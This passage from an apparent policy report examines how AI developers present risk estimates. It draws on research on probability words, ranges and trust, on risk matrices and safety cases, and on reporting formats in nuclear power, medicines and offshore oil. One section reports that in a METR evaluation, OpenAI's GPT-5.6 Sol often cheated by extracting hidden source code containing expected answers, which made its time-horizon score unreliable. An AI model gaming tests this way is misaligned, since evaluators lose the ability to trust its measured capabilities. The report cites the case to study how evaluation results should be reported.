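AI reports have the same kind of problem. If the AI developer in the ransomware example says its account monitoring "catches 80% of criminals with a 1% false alarm rate", a regulator might conclude that a flagged account almost certainly belongs to a criminal. But if 10 in every 10,000 accounts belong to criminals, the system flags 8 of them along with about 100 innocent customers. Only about 7% of flagged accounts belong to criminals, so if the developer reported them all to the police, most of the people reported would be innocent.

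The evidence is less direct for a plain estimate such as "130 firms in 100,000", because readers don't need Bayes' theorem to understand it. Counts probably help there too, but these experiments didn't test that.

### What readers think "very unlikely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Anthropic gave no such ranges for "low" and "very low" in its February summary table.

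Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand probability words such as "very likely" as the IPCC intends. They recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the writers had in mind and gave the lowest and highest values they thought plausible. One group saw only the words, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence. One of these groups saw the official range and the other saw a narrower one.

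Readers interpreted the probability words as closer to the middle of the scale than the official definitions. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the top of the official range. The table of definitions helped only a little. When the sentences included numbers, the share of best estimates outside the official ranges fell from 53% to 41%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%.

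Awkward wording may explain some of this, but it probably isn't the main cause. One of the three sentences for "very unlikely" was about heat waves that "will not continue to become more frequent", and the double negative could confuse readers. But the team found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger survey that found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and numbers beside the words improved their answers. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the words as intended, and 40% did so when they also saw the numbers.

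A report could define its probability words the way people already use them. Budescu's group derived new ranges from what American respondents said the four phrases meant, then checked them against the British and Australian answers. About 40% of readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This improvement takes little effort, but most readings still fall outside the intended range.

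IPCC authors disagreed about whether they needed to change anything. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one who wanted the panel to consider the findings carefully. Another saw no reason to change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection". But people who misread a word don't usually realise it, so a lack of objections is poor evidence of understanding.

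*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with 924 people and the scale that US intelligence agencies use. Numbers in brackets after each phrase raised average agreement with the official meaning from 32% to 66%. Definitions that readers had to click on or hover over made little difference. A developer that defines "low" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to ignore the definition.

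Official scales also disagree. A probability of 15% is "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale, where the phrase means 5% to 20%, but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's. "Likely" starts at 66% for the IPCC and at 60% for NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. Translation adds another problem. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers departed further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did.

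Experts also differ over what they mean by these words. For *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, researchers asked professional forecasters and the people who use their forecasts in Scotland what "likely" means. Ten of the 19 forecasters put it at 50% or less, and one put it at 8%. If two AI developers both call a risk "unlikely", their staff may mean different things.

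*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which the EU's food safety agency (EFSA) wrote for its own assessments, says the literature unanimously criticises probability words used alone. That description seems fair given the evidence above.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers might worry that readers will trust them less if they print a range such as "105 to 180" beside an estimate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

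In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 among people who saw only the number, 4.31 among those who also saw the range and 3.51 among those who read about the uncertainty in words. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance.

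Across the four experiments combined, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while stating the uncertainty in a sentence lowered it by 0.55. A range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while a sentence reduced it slightly. Readers of a live article on the BBC site saw the unemployment rate either as 3.9% or as 3.9% with "between 3.7% and 4.1%" added. The range made them see the figure as less certain but didn't measurably change their trust in it or in the statisticians.

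These figures describe the present, whereas most AI risk estimates are forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied both kinds in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In their first study, 10,519 participants in 12 countries read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Adding a sentence about uncertainty instead lowered trust in both the number and its source by more.

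In the second study, 2,309 people in Britain read about either the previous week's COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some readers also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Trust was no lower among readers who saw a range, even for the forecast. But these readers also didn't rate the number as any more uncertain than other readers did. Perhaps trust didn't fall because many people paid no attention to the range.

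Some older results are less favourable to giving a range. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a range around a forecast of COVID-19 deaths reduced general trust in scientists. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups on breast screening in which a range confused women with less education and made them trust the information less. A range probably needs a sentence explaining it.

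Readers may also notice a range without taking in its width. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range around the unemployment figure, which hardly changed how uncertain people thought the figure was. Budescu and colleagues, however, found that narrower percentage ranges did lead readers to narrower interpretations. One possible reason for the difference is that everyone knows percentages run from 0 to 100, while few people know whether an uncertainty of 142,000 people is large for an unemployment figure. In the ransomware report, the limit of 150 would give the reader something to compare the range with.

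The results on trust may not apply to companies. The sources in these experiments were official reports, civil servants and researchers, whereas an AI developer makes money if its model goes on sale. Readers might take a wide range from a company as a sign of honesty or as an excuse. In any case, readers ought to trust the figure of 130 less if the developer barely knows how many criminals will try, so keeping trust high isn't the goal.

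### How a risk matrix can rank the smaller risk higher

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers report risks in a matrix. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

Suppose a risk matrix rates yearly likelihood as low (under 10%), medium (10% to 50%) or high (over 50%). It rates damage as low (under €10 million), medium (€10 million to €100 million) or high (over €100 million). A harm that is medium on both scales gets an overall rating of "medium", and one with low likelihood and medium damage gets "low".

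| | Likelihood | Damage if it happens | Expected damage | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 12% | €11 million | €1.3 million | Medium |
| Harm B | 9% | €90 million | €8.1 million | Low |

B's expected damage (likelihood multiplied by damage) is six times A's, but the matrix wrongly ranks A higher because of its bands. B's likelihood is just below the 10% line, and €11 million and €90 million fall in the same damage band.

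Narrower bands would make such errors smaller but wouldn't remove them. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks.

The problem gets worse when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A simpler matrix might have one dividing line at 50% likelihood and another at €50 million, rating a harm "high" if both figures are above their lines, "low" if both are below, and "medium" otherwise. If the percentage and the damage in millions add up to 75 for every harm on the list, every "medium" harm has lower expected damage than every "low" one. For example, a 60% chance of losing €15 million rates "medium", with expected damage of €9 million, while a 40% chance of losing €35 million rates "low", with expected damage of €14 million. A regulator who used this matrix to set priorities would do worse than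 one who chose at random. AI risks may well follow a similar pattern, with frequent, milder harms such as scams at one end and rare catastrophes at the other.

Developers can reasonably use risk matrices internally to sort a long list quickly, as long as they don't use them for close decisions. But an outside reader who sees only the rating can't tell which decisions are close. If a developer knows the figures well enough to choose a cell, it can publish the figures.

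### A headline number that depends on how the tester counts

Even a precise number with an interval can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the tester got it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the AI completes half the time.

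The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
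| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated; far beyond the test's reliable range |

Each treatment has a reasonable case. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it may be able to do so without cheating, and finding a hidden answer is a skill that matters for security. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied mainly on other test results, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

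The first interval ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates. It covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR has decided to count cheating as failure. A reader who sees "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" would reasonably but wrongly assume that the interval covers everything METR is unsure about.

The ransomware estimate could have the same flaw. The developer may not count a firm that restores its files from a backup within a day as having suffered a loss, while a competitor does. The developer might then report 130 losses and the competitor 200, even though their models are equally dangerous. Readers couldn't tell from either interval that the definitions differ.

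### Reading the argument as well as the number

A safety case is harder to follow than a single estimate because the reader has to judge whether each claim supports the one above it. Even people who work on safety cases have trouble with the language. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) report that they sometimes had difficulty interpreting the precise meaning of words in the cyberattack template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues. The template's top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The paper recommends defining "unacceptable" with a probability and an amount of harm, as the ransomware developer did with its limit of 150.

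A safety case can also involve two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the probability of the harm. The other is confidence in the argument, meaning how likely it is that the evidence supports the top claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the record of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20, where the 95% describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather.

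Confidence in an argument falls quickly as the argument gets longer. If a claim depends on seven independent components, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each. For overall confidence to reach 95%, confidence in each component must be about 99.3% (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With illustrative values between 60% and 90% for the seven components, Barrett and colleagues calculate an overall confidence of only 17%.

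That 17% means the argument leaves a lot unresolved. The system may still be perfectly safe, but readers could easily mistake the figure for an 83% chance of disaster. The method also treats every component as necessary, so the figure could be higher if several separate lines of evidence support one claim. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument but should not be trusted as absolute values. A report for non-experts should probably leave them out, or at least never print them next to the probability of harm.

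Barrett and colleagues propose a one-page diagram for executives and regulators without technical training. It would rate the quality of the evidence and argument and the degree of scientific agreement, and add a figure for confidence. They draw on general research into risk communication and say such visuals need testing, ideally in randomised trials with different groups of readers.

None of the experiments on frequencies, probability words or trust had lay readers follow a safety argument, so they don't show whether a diagram or prose works better. Gaps are easier to see in a diagram, but the reader has to learn the symbols first. Researchers could compare the two by giving half the readers the ransomware case in Goal Structuring Notation and the rest a one-page prose version, then asking both groups which claim has no evidence behind it.

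### Presentation rules that follow

Together, the experiments and the worked cases support a short set of rules:

- Define the harm before giving its probability. Budescu and colleagues recommend this because readers can't interpret "unlikely" consistently if they disagree about what is unlikely.
- Give the totals with and without the model, as counts out of the same number of firms or people.
- Put a numerical range next to every probability word, each time it appears.
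- Give a central estimate with a range, not just a sentence saying that the estimate is uncertain.
- State the limit and the chance of exceeding it.
- Name the assumption or counting rule that would change the result most.
- Don't rank risks by their matrix rating.

The third and fourth rules have the strongest experimental support. The second has good support for test results and weaker support for simple estimates. The last three rest on arithmetic and on cases like METR's, not on trials with readers.

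Barrett and colleagues advise writers to state the chance that a harm will happen instead of the chance that it won't, because the positive version may encourage people to take more risk. They cite medical evidence that patients accept a drug more readily when told that 90% of people have no side effects. But choosing the more worrying version also steers the reader. Writers can avoid the choice by giving both figures, which takes only a few more words, as in "130 firms in 100,000 suffer a loss and 99,870 don't."

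The result for the shop owner might read: "In an ordinary year, 100 of the region's 100,000 small firms suffer a ransomware loss. With this model on sale, we expect about 130, though the number will probably be between 105 and 180. Our limit is 150, and there is about a one in four chance of exceeding it. If criminals use the model twice as much as we assume, we would expect 160."

### Rare and unprecedented harms

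The ransomware example suits these rules because ransomware attacks are common enough to be counted. For AI risks that are only somewhat unfamiliar, the evidence from climate and health probably applies fairly well. People misread probability words in the same direction in all 25 samples of the international survey, so there is little reason to expect them to read those words more accurately in a system card. "Low risk" is even vaguer than "unlikely" because it mixes likelihood with severity.

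Risks of rare catastrophes are harder to communicate. The lowest phrase in the climate experiments, "very unlikely", covers anything under 10%, and the lowest on the IPCC's full scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers anything under 1%. The catastrophe threshold sketched by Buhl, Sett and colleagues is one in ten million per year, which is 100,000 times smaller than 1%. The experiments don't show whether readers can tell one in ten million from one in a hundred thousand, and both would be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale. Expressing the risk as a count doesn't help much either, because ten million versions of next year are much harder to picture than 10,000 firms.

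The severity of an event may also change how people interpret probability words. Budescu and colleagues cite earlier work by Patt and Schrag that shows this effect. The avalanche study suggests that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche "high". An AI developer's staff might likewise describe a small chance of mass casualties as "high", and their readers would have no way of knowing how small a chance they meant.

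For harms that have never happened, the main problem is often the quality of the evidence. Kerr and colleagues call this indirect uncertainty, as opposed to direct uncertainty about the number itself. Both sets of trust experiments tested only direct uncertainty. A developer could write that the yearly risk of losing control of its model is "one in a million, range one in ten million to one in 100,000". The experiments suggest that readers would trust this more than a plain statement that nobody knows, even if the developer had guessed all three numbers. A developer that can only guess should leave the number out and explain what it has tested, what it hasn't and which result would change its mind, even though readers may trust it less for admitting this.

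## Fixed reporting formats for expert reviewers in nuclear power, medicines and offshore oil

American nuclear regulators have long asked companies to list open technical questions in a section of the report they file before building a reactor. For each question, the company describes the research that should answer it, when the answer is due, and what it will do if the results are bad. An AI developer that can't estimate the risk of losing control of its model could report that gap in much the same way.

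Nuclear power reports follow a fixed format with numbered headings. Medicine developers also report in a fixed order, and offshore oil platform operators follow a list of required contents. All three formats are for specialists, but they standardise different things.

### Nuclear power: a numbered report and a matching review plan

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civil reactors, sets out the nuclear format in *Standard Format and Content of Safety Analysis Reports for Nuclear Power Plants* (1978), its Regulatory Guide 1.70. An applicant files a preliminary safety analysis report to get a construction permit and a final one to get an operating licence. Both reports have the same 17 chapters.

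| Chapters | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of the plant, comparison with similar plants, open technical questions |
| 2 | The site: population, nearby industry, weather, floods, earthquakes |
| 3–10 | Design of the buildings, reactor, cooling, emergency systems, controls, power supply and turbine |
| 11–12 | Radioactive waste and radiation protection |
| 13–14 | Staffing, training, emergency plans and start-up tests |
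| 15 | Accident analyses |
| 16–17 | Operating limits and quality assurance |

The guide specifies presentation in detail, including the weight of the paper and the holes for the binder. Applicants should give limits of error for their numbers where they can, and mark every revised passage with a vertical line in the margin. The first chapter should give an NRC reviewer a basic understanding of the whole plant without having to read the other 16.

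Applicants should keep the guide's numbering down to at least the third digit, so the analysis of floods is always in section 2.4.2. The NRC's staff can then turn to the section with the same number in their own manual, the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2018), which first appeared in 1975. A few sections of the report have no counterpart in the plan. For the rest, the plan covers:

- which team reviews the section, and what it should examine
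- which other sections the result affects
- the acceptance criteria, with the regulations behind them
- the review procedure, step by step
- the findings that the staff must be able to support at the end

Under the NRC's review plan, teams reviewing different plants look for the same things and apply the same criteria, which is the plan's main purpose. Because the NRC publishes the plan, applicants and the public can also see in advance what counts as a good enough answer. The EU's Code of Practice lists what a Model Report must contain but has no matching plan for the officials who read the reports.

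A fixed order also makes gaps obvious. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote the format because most safety reports lacked the information its staff needed to finish the review, and the staff repeatedly had to ask for more. In 1971 the commission announced that it would first check each application for completeness and wouldn't start a full review if there were serious gaps.

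Neither the format nor the plan is compulsory. The NRC accepts reports in other formats, but warns that they may take longer to review and that its staff are more likely to think them incomplete. Since 1982, applicants have had a legal duty to identify every difference between their design or methods and the plan's acceptance criteria, and to show why their alternative still satisfies the regulations. A similar rule for AI would let a developer use a new kind of test, as long as it explained the change.

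The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body with more than 170 member states, recommends a similar format for use worldwide. Its 2021 safety guide SSG-61, *Format and Content of the Safety Analysis Report for Nuclear Power Plants*, has 21 chapters. The first 17 closely match the American ones, and the other four cover human factors, emergencies, the environment and decommissioning. The guide also has a standard layout for describing each important system in the plant, whether it is a pump or a control panel.

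Operators don't have to follow SSG-61 word for word, and should agree the details with their regulator. But the IAEA's higher-level requirements oblige each national regulator to issue guidance on the format and content of the documents it wants. None of the AI laws in California, New York or Illinois requires an agency to do this.

The American format, Regulatory Guide 1.70, is out of date in some respects. According to the NRC's August 2025 *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, the current edition is still the one from 1978, and it doesn't fully cover small and advanced reactors. The staff had recommended withdrawing it in 2014, once newer guidance had absorbed its contents, but applicants were still using it. The company applying to build a small reactor at Clinch River relied on it and three other guidance documents. The NRC expects to finish a successor in December 2028.

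This supports the objection that a fixed format keeps practice from changing, since a format can stay in use for decades after its authors want to replace it. The same review weakens the objection that regulators lack the staff. The NRC estimates that the successor will take about three full-time staff and 12 months, even though the industry's reports are much longer than anything an AI developer publishes.

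### Medicines: one order for three regulators

A company that wants to sell a new medicine sends regulators a dossier of laboratory results, animal studies and clinical trials. Until the early 2000s, companies had to arrange this material differently for each major market. Japan required a summary called the GAIYO, Europe required expert reports with tables, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had its own guidance.

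Regulators and drug companies from the three regions had worked together since 1990 in a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). In November 2000 they agreed on a shared format, the Common Technical Document (CTD). The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021) sets out the format's five modules.

| Module | Content | Main reviewers |
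|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms and the proposed label, in each region's own format | Administrative and labelling staff |
| 2 | Overviews and summaries of modules 3 to 5 | All reviewers |
| 3 | Quality: how the company makes and tests the medicine | Chemists and manufacturing specialists |
| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | Pharmacologists and toxicologists |
| 5 | Reports of studies in people | Doctors and statisticians |

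The dossier is arranged in layers of increasing detail. Module 2 opens with an introduction to the medicine that should normally fit on one page. The overviews then interpret the evidence, longer summaries follow, and modules 3 to 5 contain the full study reports. The layout is the same for every medicine, so a toxicologist who doubts a sentence in the overview knows where to look to trace it to the study behind it.

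The one-page introduction is written for specialists and covers the drug's class, how it works and its proposed use. Patients get separate documents, such as leaflets.

The CTD fixes the order of the evidence but, according to the guideline, doesn't indicate which studies a company needs to do. EUPATI's *Format of the Submission*, a training text for patient advocates, likewise says the format gives no information about the specific content of each part beyond the headings. This works because other ICH guidelines cover the studies themselves. Without similar rules for tests and units, a fixed order wouldn't make AI developers' results comparable.

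### What the common dossier has saved

The case for the CTD rested on saving time. According to the European Medicines Agency's text, a common format will "significantly reduce the time and resources" companies need to compile applications and will make reviews easier. An official of the American drug industry's trade association told PharmaVoice (2001) that the CTD would "dramatically reduce the work involved for companies". Both were forecasts made before anyone had to use the format.

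Later accounts of the CTD are positive. Doerr, Hunt and Rago (2011) wrote that the shared format was sparing companies and regulators the work of assembling and reviewing a separate submission for each region. This is very plausible, because companies no longer have to rearrange thousands of pages for each market. Ross (2010), a master's thesis on the electronic version, found that the benefits exceeded the difficulties, but by less than earlier studies had claimed. Nobody seems to have published a good before-and-after count of the hours saved, so citing the CTD as proof that a common AI format would save money goes beyond the evidence.

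Changing a shared format is also awkward. ICH released a new structure for the quality module in May 2025. RAPS's *Industry calls for synchronized implementation of ICH M4Q(R2)*, from March 2026, reports that the American trade association supports the revision. But drug companies want regulators to switch at the same time, so that companies don't have to maintain two versions of the same dossier.

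### Offshore oil: a list of contents and an open argument

On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killing 167 people. The night crew had started a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its pipework. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in November 1990, found that the operator's management had been too easily satisfied that its safety systems were working. He concluded that operators should have to show that they had found and controlled the major hazards on each platform, because detailed rules and inspections weren't enough.

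The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made safety cases a legal requirement. Most UK platforms now come under a 2015 version. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, and it must then follow the procedures the case describes. The regulator is a partnership between the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the government's offshore environmental regulator. Specialists in subjects such as fire, structures and wells assess the case. The operator must review it thoroughly at least every five years.

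The law lists what the case must contain, including drawings of the platform and its equipment, its location and the local sea conditions, the maximum number of people on board, the pipelines and wells, and the protection against fire, explosion and toxic gas. The operator must also show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken suitable measures to control them.

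Operators mostly decide for themselves how to make that demonstration. The regulations don't prescribe a notation or an order of chapters, so two operators can argue for the safety of similar platforms in quite different ways. A reviewer can check that all the required particulars are there, but can't rely on a fixed section number, such as 2.4.2 for floods, to find a topic.

This freedom is meant to stop operators from treating the argument as someone else's paperwork, as they could if the regulator wrote it. Ending that attitude was part of what Cullen wanted. The freedom also suits platforms that differ a lot in age and design. However, outsiders would find it hard to compare cases, even if they could read them.

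### Whether the public may read the cases

In the UK, operators don't have to publish their offshore safety cases, and HSE doesn't routinely release them. Members of the public can request one under freedom of information and environmental information laws, but HSE may withhold parts of it, for example to protect commercial secrets or security. However, the operator has to consult the safety representatives of the workers on a platform when it prepares or revises the case.

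Australia has a similar regime. Its offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, also assesses safety cases without publishing them, but it does publish the environment plans that operators must submit. The public can therefore read how a company would respond to an oil spill, but not its argument that an explosion on the platform is unlikely.

American nuclear reports are more open. The NRC puts most licensing documents on a public docket but withholds security details and trade secrets. Applicants that rely on a confidential technical report must also cite a non-confidential summary of it. The IAEA suggests that operators consider preparing a second version of the safety analysis report, without sensitive information, for consulting the public. This would meet the demand for publication, but removing sensitive information doesn't make a report of several thousand pages easier to follow.

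A strong safety-case regime can operate almost entirely between a company and its regulator. An AI law copied from the offshore rules could therefore give officials better evidence but give non-experts, such as a shop owner, nothing to read.

### Whether the format or the methods came first

Some older industries settled their methods before they fixed their reporting formats, but others did not. Their history therefore gives only mixed support to the explanation that AI lacks a common format because its science is too immature.

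| | Format | Already settled | Came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | First guide 1966; standard format 1972 | General design criteria (1971) | Review plan (1975); first full study of accident probabilities (1975) |
| Medicines | Agreed 2000; in use from 2003 | Many of the requirements for tests and trials | Fixed structure for weighing benefits against risks (2016) |
| UK offshore oil | List of contents 1992 | Risk analysis from onshore plants and from Norway's offshore industry | HSE's published assessment principles (1998) |

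Medicines fit the immaturity argument best. According to the European Medicines Agency's text, the three regions had already achieved "considerable harmonisation" of their technical requirements while each still organised the documents its own way. The format came ten years into the project, and the part of the dossier that weighs a drug's benefits against its risks had no detailed structure until 2016.

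The nuclear industry fixed its format much earlier in its development. The first full-scale American nuclear power station started up in 1957, and applicants had a general guide to the contents of their reports by 1966. The standard format followed in 1972, before the regulator had written the review plan that would define acceptable answers and before anyone had published a full estimate of how likely a reactor was to have a severe accident. That estimate appeared in 1975, and engineers argued over it for years.

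The nuclear format survived because the regulator kept changing it. Between October 1972 and September 1975, the regulator issued 38 updates to individual sections and then merged them into a new edition. Some changes came from the staff's work on the review plan, as they learned what information they needed to judge an answer, and the format also helped to develop the methods.

The UK had regulations in force less than five years after the Piper Alpha disaster, which shows how quickly a government can act when it has a reason to. But it borrowed its methods from industries that had been developing them for a decade or more, and it left operators to make the safety argument, which is the hardest part.

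A fixed format for AI reports needn't wait for agreement on methods. The nuclear regulator asked for accident analyses in a fixed place before it had agreed on criteria for judging them. Nuclear engineers in 1972 did know more about reactors than anyone now knows about frontier models, since they had established physics and long experience with pressure vessels. We should therefore expect an AI format to need many revisions and to have some empty fields.

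### A safety case that missed the fire

A complete and well-organised document can still be wrong. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air. The pipe's position had been a danger for decades.

BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought a careful one would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

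According to the review, people at every stage assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as finished. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards on weak grounds and rated the fire risk from the hot pipe "tolerable". QinetiQ supported the result without checking it properly.

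An open hazard resembles the claim in the ransomware diagram that had no evidence beneath it. Showing such a gap helps only if a reviewer looks for gaps and has the authority to refuse approval. The Nimrod safety case had an author, a customer and an independent adviser, as Buhl and colleagues recommend for AI, but it failed because none of them did their job.

The American nuclear format failed in a different way, by leaving out an important subject. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, operators misread a fairly small loss of coolant and shut down the emergency cooling that would have protected the reactor. Regulatory Guide 1.70 had a chapter on accidents and a section on training, but no chapter on how people would read the instruments. The NRC added lessons from the accident to its review plan in 1981, and human factors now has its own chapter in SSG-61. A fixed list of headings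 makes reviewers thorough about the subjects on it, but may make them less likely to ask about anything else.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, sees a more basic problem than careless work. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. People told to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. She wants engineers to try to show that it is unsafe, which is the purpose of hazard analysis, while they can still change the design.

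She adds that a safety case based on probabilities tends to leave out what is hard to quantify, such as software errors and bad management. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches to regulation.

The argument about bias is persuasive, at least for companies that write their own safety cases. Psychologists have documented confirmation bias in many settings, and the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case are a clear example, because they believed the aircraft was safe anyway. AI developers have another reason to reach a favourable conclusion, because they can't sell a model that they find too dangerous. But the same bias can affect a company that fills in a standard form or writes a system card with no argument, since it also wants its product to pass. In those documents the faulty reasoning may be harder to spot because nobody has written it down.

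### How advocates of safety cases reply

Advocates usually reply that the failures come from bad practice. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed much of Goal Structuring Notation, listed common faults in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), before the Nimrod inquiry reported. They included cases written to excuse a finished design, cases that sit unread on a shelf, and diagrams that look convincing because they are diagrams. This reply has some force, but if advocates used it every time a case failed, no failure would ever count against the method.

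Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. He also advised that they be succinct, written in-house, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He complained that they were too long and obscurely worded, even though their readers were engineers and officers. In his view, the people responsible for the Nimrod could lose sight of a deadly hazard in a pile of paper, so plain writing matters for experts too.

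Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International answer the charge of bias more directly in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want authors and reviewers to search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. The safety case then records each defeater and how the author dealt with it. In the ransomware example, one defeater would be that criminals may use the model more often than the experts expect. The developer would have to produce evidence against this, lower its confidence or raise its estimate.

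Recording defeaters adds some of Leveson's search for ways a system could be unsafe to the safety case, and it gives outsiders a list of objections to check. But the safety case's author may choose easy objections. Anthropic, for example, chose which possible failures to list in its August risk report. Nuclear licensing deals with this problem by separating the author from the reviewer. The applicant argues that the plant is safe, and the NRC's staff carry out what the review plan calls an independent evaluation, using criteria the applicant didn't write. The NRC can then refuse a licence. AI developers can already ask outside testers to look for defeaters, but in most places those testers can't stop a release.

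## Risk information written for patients, workers and neighbours

Specialists use nuclear safety reports, drug dossiers and offshore safety cases to make decisions on other people's behalf. EU law also entitles some of the people at risk to written information about the danger, including patients with artificial hips, workers who handle solvents and families living next to chemical plants. Companies mostly draw this information from the same technical files that their regulators or inspectors can see, much as an AI developer would if it wrote a lay summary of its risk assessment.

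### One medical device, two kinds of reader

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance for every implant and other devices in the highest risk class, except custom-made devices and those still under investigation. Under Article 32, which Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)* reprints, the summary must be clear to the intended user "and, if relevant, to the patient". Anyone should be able to read it in Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices. *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* explains that manufacturers previously didn't have to publish clinical data when a device entered the EU market, although European rules for medicines and US rules for devices already required it.

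The official template is in *Summary of safety and clinical performance* (2022), guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of national representatives. The template isn't binding, but it covers everything the regulation requires. It has one part for health professionals and another for patients. Manufacturers should include the patient part for any implant that comes with a patient card and for any top-risk device that patients use themselves.

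| Subject | Part for professionals | Part for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Device and its use | Class, certifying body, who should and shouldn't have it | The same basics with fewer reference numbers |
| Risks | Side effects and other remaining risks, with rates over time; warnings; recalls and similar actions | How the manufacturer controls the risks, what risks remain, when to contact a doctor |
| Clinical evidence | Design, results and limits of each study | What the evidence rests on, and whether the design is new |
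| Alternatives | Benefits and risks compared with other treatments | A general description, with advice to ask a doctor |
| Training | What the user needs | Only if patients handle the device themselves |
| Technical standards | A full list | Left out |

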